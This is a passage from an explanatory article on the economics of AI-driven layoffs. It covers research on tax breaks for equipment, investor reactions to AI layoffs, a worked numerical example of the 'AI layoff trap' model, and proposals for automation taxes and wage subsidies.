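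These are relative gains, so some of the jobs may have been taken from other plants, as in the earlier example of two chair factories. The results are similar for whole industries within a state, so it is unlikely that plants were only taking business from nearby competitors. But one industry's growth can also reduce jobs in others, and factory machines may affect jobs differently from office software.

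Tuzel and Zhang (2021), in *Economic Stimulus at the Expense of Routine‐Task Jobs*, studied states that adopted a similar tax break and found a less favourable pattern. Eligible firms hired additional skilled employees immediately, then cut routine jobs within about two years, with no significant change in total employment. Tuzel and Zhang also looked at investment in computers, which may replace routine work more readily than factory equipment.

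The findings on factories are strong evidence that subsidising equipment doesn't generally destroy jobs. They don't refute Acemoglu and colleagues' model, because a general tax break also encourages firms to buy better or more machines for tasks already automated, which raises demand for workers. In one of the model's scenarios, the best policy is to lower the tax on capital slightly and add a separate tax on automation.

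Acemoglu and colleagues prefer to fix general tax rates, arguing that raising corporate taxes and making depreciation less generous would address excessive automation better than taxing wealthy individuals. Acemoglu told Brookings that this would leave decisions to firms but remove artificial incentives for "less-than-worthwhile automation". Based on Curtis and colleagues' estimates, however, ending the depreciation break could reduce factory jobs. Lower taxes on pay would narrow the gap between taxes on labor and capital without that risk, though the government would have to replace the revenue.

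### Showing investors a return

Managers who have spent heavily on AI have to show investors that it was worth the money. Cutting staff lowers the reported wage bill within months, while the damage from slower service or lost expertise may take years to show up.

In Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026), the researcher Mark Ma describes a study in which he and his colleagues collected hundreds of announcements of AI investments and layoffs by American public companies over five years, along with financial reports and millions of Glassdoor employee reviews. When announcements of AI investment became more frequent, so did announcements of job cuts caused by AI. Some companies cut jobs before they invested, to free up money for AI.

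Share prices hardly moved on average when companies announced these layoffs. Investors rewarded some of them, including the payments company Block, but in more than half of cases the reaction was negative or close to zero. Employees' comments about AI were much more negative than their reviews in general, and companies whose staff viewed AI more negatively tended to be less productive. Ma concludes that layoffs are self-defeating because they turn employees against the tools meant to make them more efficient.

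These correlations don't establish cause. A company's troubles may cause both unhappy staff and low productivity. Employees may also dislike an AI tool because it slows them down, which would explain both the complaints and the low productivity. And announcements of AI investment and AI layoffs could have risen together because companies now mention AI in more of their announcements. A better test would compare similar firms that adopted the same AI at the same time, some with layoffs and some without.

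The share price result is also hard to interpret. Investors may have expected the cuts already, or taken them as a sign of falling sales. So-so automation would also produce a reaction near zero, since saving $4 an hour adds very little to a supermarket's value. But the result does count against the explanation that managers cut jobs to raise the share price, because managers with that aim would usually be disappointed. The pressure to cut is more likely to come from profit targets or the need for cash.

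As Brown reports in *The lure of 'so-so technology,' and how to avoid it*, Acemoglu would like managers' pay to depend on more than the company's stock market value. That might encourage managers to think further ahead. But it would probably do little to prevent AI layoffs if the stock market doesn't reward most of them.

### Expecting too much, or hoping to learn

Some firms automate because they overestimate what machines can do. Tesla tried to fully automate its assembly plant in California, but the machines malfunctioned and caused delays. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, later admitted that the attempt was a mistake. Acemoglu told Brown that hype must have been a critical part of the explanation, and that many other companies automate too much because they copy what others do.

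Unlike a tax gap, this mistake costs firms money, which gives them a reason to correct it. Commonwealth Bank reversed its job cuts a month after announcing them. Firms may take longer to correct the mistake when all their competitors make it too, because no rival is taking their customers by offering better service. Even a quick reversal can come too late for a worker who has already accepted a worse job. A few well-known failures don't show how common such mistakes are. Firms can guard against them by running the machine alongside the staff before dismissing anyone, which costs little compared with hiring people back.

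A firm may also adopt a machine it knows is mediocre, to gather data and improve it. Suppose the supermarket's machines cost $84 an hour at first, $4 more than the cashiers they replace. If the shop is open 4,000 hours a year, it loses $16,000 a year. If the machines improve until they cost $30 an hour, they will save $200,000 a year, enough to cover more than ten years of the earlier losses.

But the shop could keep its cashiers and buy the better machine once someone else has perfected it. Starting early is worthwhile only if the shop learns something it couldn't buy later. Sometimes other firms learn from the experiment too, and then the economy gains more than the firm that paid for it. A government that discouraged every machine with poor early results would prevent some of this learning. But the shop can learn a lot from a trial in one branch without replacing cashiers in all of them.

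### The layoff trap

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) argue in *The AI Layoff Trap* that firms will automate more than is best for them as a group, even without a tax gap, impatient investors or mistakes. A firm that replaces a worker with AI keeps the whole saving. The worker then has less to spend, and every firm that sells to such workers loses a little revenue, so most of the loss falls on other firms.

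In the model, *N* identical firms compete in one industry. Each automated job saves *s* an hour and reduces spending on the industry's products by

$$\ell=\lambda(1-\eta)w$$

Here *w* is the wage, λ is the share of their income that workers spend on the industry's products, and η is the share of lost pay that displaced workers recover from new jobs or benefits. Some jobs are harder to hand over to AI than others, so the cost of fitting it into the firm rises with each job, at a rate given by *k*. The share of jobs that each firm automates, and the share that would maximise the firms' combined profit, are

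$$\alpha_{\text{alone}}=\frac{s-\ell/N}{k},\qquad \alpha_{\text{together}}=\frac{s-\ell}{k}$$

Suppose seven firms each have 100 jobs that pay $20 an hour, and AI can do each job for $6, so *s* is $14. Workers spend half their income on the industry's products, and displaced workers recover 30 percent of their pay. Each automated job costs the seven firms $7 an hour in lost sales, or $1 each. With *k* at $20, each firm automates 65 jobs, although 35 would be best for the group. These proportions match one of the paper's examples.

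| Per firm, per hour | All firms automate 35 jobs | All firms automate 65 jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Wages saved, minus the cost of AI | $490 | $910 |
| Cost of fitting in the AI | $122.50 | $422.50 |
| Lost sales | $245 | $455 |
| Change in profit | +$122.50 | +$32.50 |
| Change in workers' income | −$490 | −$910 |

No firm wants to stop at 35 jobs. Automating the next job saves a firm $14, costs $7 to integrate, and loses the firm $1 in sales, so its profit rises by $6. Each of the six other firms also loses $1 in sales. A monopolist would bear all $7 of the lost sales, so it would stop at 35. If one of the seven firms stopped at 35 while the rest went on to 65, its profit would end up $57.50 below its original level, instead of $32.50 above it.

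The AI in this example saves a lot on an easy job, where it replaces $20 of labour for little more than $6. But fitting it into the 65th job costs about $13, which brings the total cost to $19, the same as the supermarket's so-so checkout. The additional jobs that competition pushes firms to automate are the ones where AI saves least.

The size of the effect depends heavily on how much workers spend in their own industry. The example assumes they spend half their income there, which is a lot. If they spent a tenth, each firm would automate 69 jobs and the best number for the group would be 63, so the gap would shrink from 30 jobs to 6. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that a model of one industry understates the problem, because displaced workers spend less in other industries too. The basic version also assumes that owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products, but this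 matters less than one might expect. If owners spent half their profits on those products, each firm would still automate 61 jobs.

A more serious objection is that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas leave out what customers save when prices fall. In the basic model, firms sell just as much after the layoffs as before, but at a lower price, so the $455 that a firm loses in sales is money its customers save. Because Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas count profits and workers' income but not this saving, their "cooperative" level of automation is the one a cartel would choose. They acknowledge, when they consider AI that also raises output, that their measure understates what people gain from lower prices. Displaced workers still lose income, but the claim that over-automation is pure waste is much weaker once customers are included. The model also has no central bank, which would normally cut interest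 rates if spending fell across the economy.

There is no direct evidence for the effect yet. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking for industries where profits fall during mass layoffs, especially those with many competing firms, such as customer support. They accept that displacement has not been large or fast enough, and describe their result as a vulnerability rather than a crisis already under way.

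They also compare possible remedies. Applied to the example, their formulas give the following results.

| Policy | Jobs each firm automates | Best number for the firms together |
|---|---|---|
| No policy | 65 | 35 |
| Universal basic income | 65 | 35 |
| Tax on profits | 65 | 35 |
| Agreement among four of the seven firms | 50 in those four, 65 in the others | 35 |
| Workers receive all the profits | 61 | 35 |
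| Retraining that helps displaced workers recover 60% of their pay | 67 | 50 |
| Tax of $6 an hour on each automated job | 35 | 35 |

A basic income gives everyone more to spend, but it doesn't change what a firm gains by automating one more job. A tax on profits doesn't change it either, since a firm that keeps 80 percent of its profit still wants that profit to be as large as possible. The taxes that Acemoglu and colleagues recommend would reduce that gain by making equipment more expensive relative to labour. Agreements between firms tend to break down because each member can earn more by ignoring them.

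Only the $6 tax closes the gap, because it charges each firm for the sales its rivals lose. The government could spend the revenue on retraining, which would reduce the tax needed later. A tax in one country might push firms to automate abroad, so Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think governments may need to coordinate.

### Can a government tell which automation to tax?

Acemoglu and colleagues also consider an automation tax that a government could use if it can't correct its general tax rates. They estimate that the best rate in the 2010s would have been about 10 percent. The tax would apply only to machines that take over tasks people still do relatively well, so firms would automate such a task only if doing so cut its cost by more than about 10 percent.

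A tax of this kind can deter firms from buying machines that save little money without deterring them from buying machines that save a lot. It would raise the cost of the supermarket's $76 machines to about $84, so the supermarket would keep its $80 cashiers. The $30 machines would cost $33 and still save $47. Officials wouldn't have to know which machine was better, but they would have to know that both had taken over cashiers' work.

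Katz doubts that they could. The tax code classifies assets by type and lifespan, not by the tasks they perform, and even a narrow category such as software includes both products that help workers and products that replace them. AI makes the two harder to separate, because a firm can use the same model to advise its support staff or to answer customers without them. Zwick expects firms to relabel whatever they buy. The existing depreciation break has created a consulting industry that helps companies reclassify parts of their buildings as shorter-lived assets.

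The government could instead tax firms that cut staff after they invest. But firms cut staff for many reasons, as Katz points out, so the tax would also penalise a company that had simply lost customers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think payroll records, purchase records and compulsory reporting would allow a rough measurement. These records would show what a firm bought and how many people it employs, but not who now does the work. Montefiore hospital and the nurses' union couldn't agree on who was now doing the work of 12 jobs.

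A tax on automation could do harm if it discouraged the wrong technology. Katz gives the example of self-driving lorries, which might look like so-so automation if they displaced many drivers and saved little at first. They might later make long-distance transport cheap enough to open new markets and create other jobs. Katz also cites French research in which automation increased employment in industries that face foreign competition, so a tax there could reduce the employment it was supposed to protect. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that even a perfectly designed automation tax would bring a benefit of only 0.09 percent of consumption, or 90 cents for every $1,000 people spend. Modest costs of enforcement and avoidance could cancel that benefit.

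Recent proposals to tax AI are even less precise. According to the Cato Institute, the economist Simon Johnson has called a tax on computing power a sensible way to slow automation. Such a tax would fall on both a tool that helps a doctor and one that replaces a clerk. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, argue that AI taxes should distinguish between final services and productive investment. That may be a good way to raise revenue, but it doesn't separate so-so automation from the useful kind, because firms invest in both.

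Other groups think the main question is how to tax the gains. The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* predicts that a specific AI tax would achieve far less than its supporters hope, and recommends stronger taxes on capital income. The tax policy think tank ITEP (2026) sets out several options, including higher taxes on wealthy investors and large corporations, without endorsing a single AI tax. These measures could fund help for displaced workers whether or not the automation raised productivity.

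Making labour cheaper can discourage so-so automation without the government having to identify it. Katz suggests wage subsidies for workers at risk of displacement. If a subsidy or a lower payroll tax reduced the supermarket's cost per cashier from $20 to $18.50, four cashiers would cost $74, and the shop would have no reason to buy the $76 machines, though it would still buy the $30 ones. The policy would work less well if wages rose and offset part of the reduction. It would also be expensive, because the government would be subsidising many workers whom no machine was about to replace.
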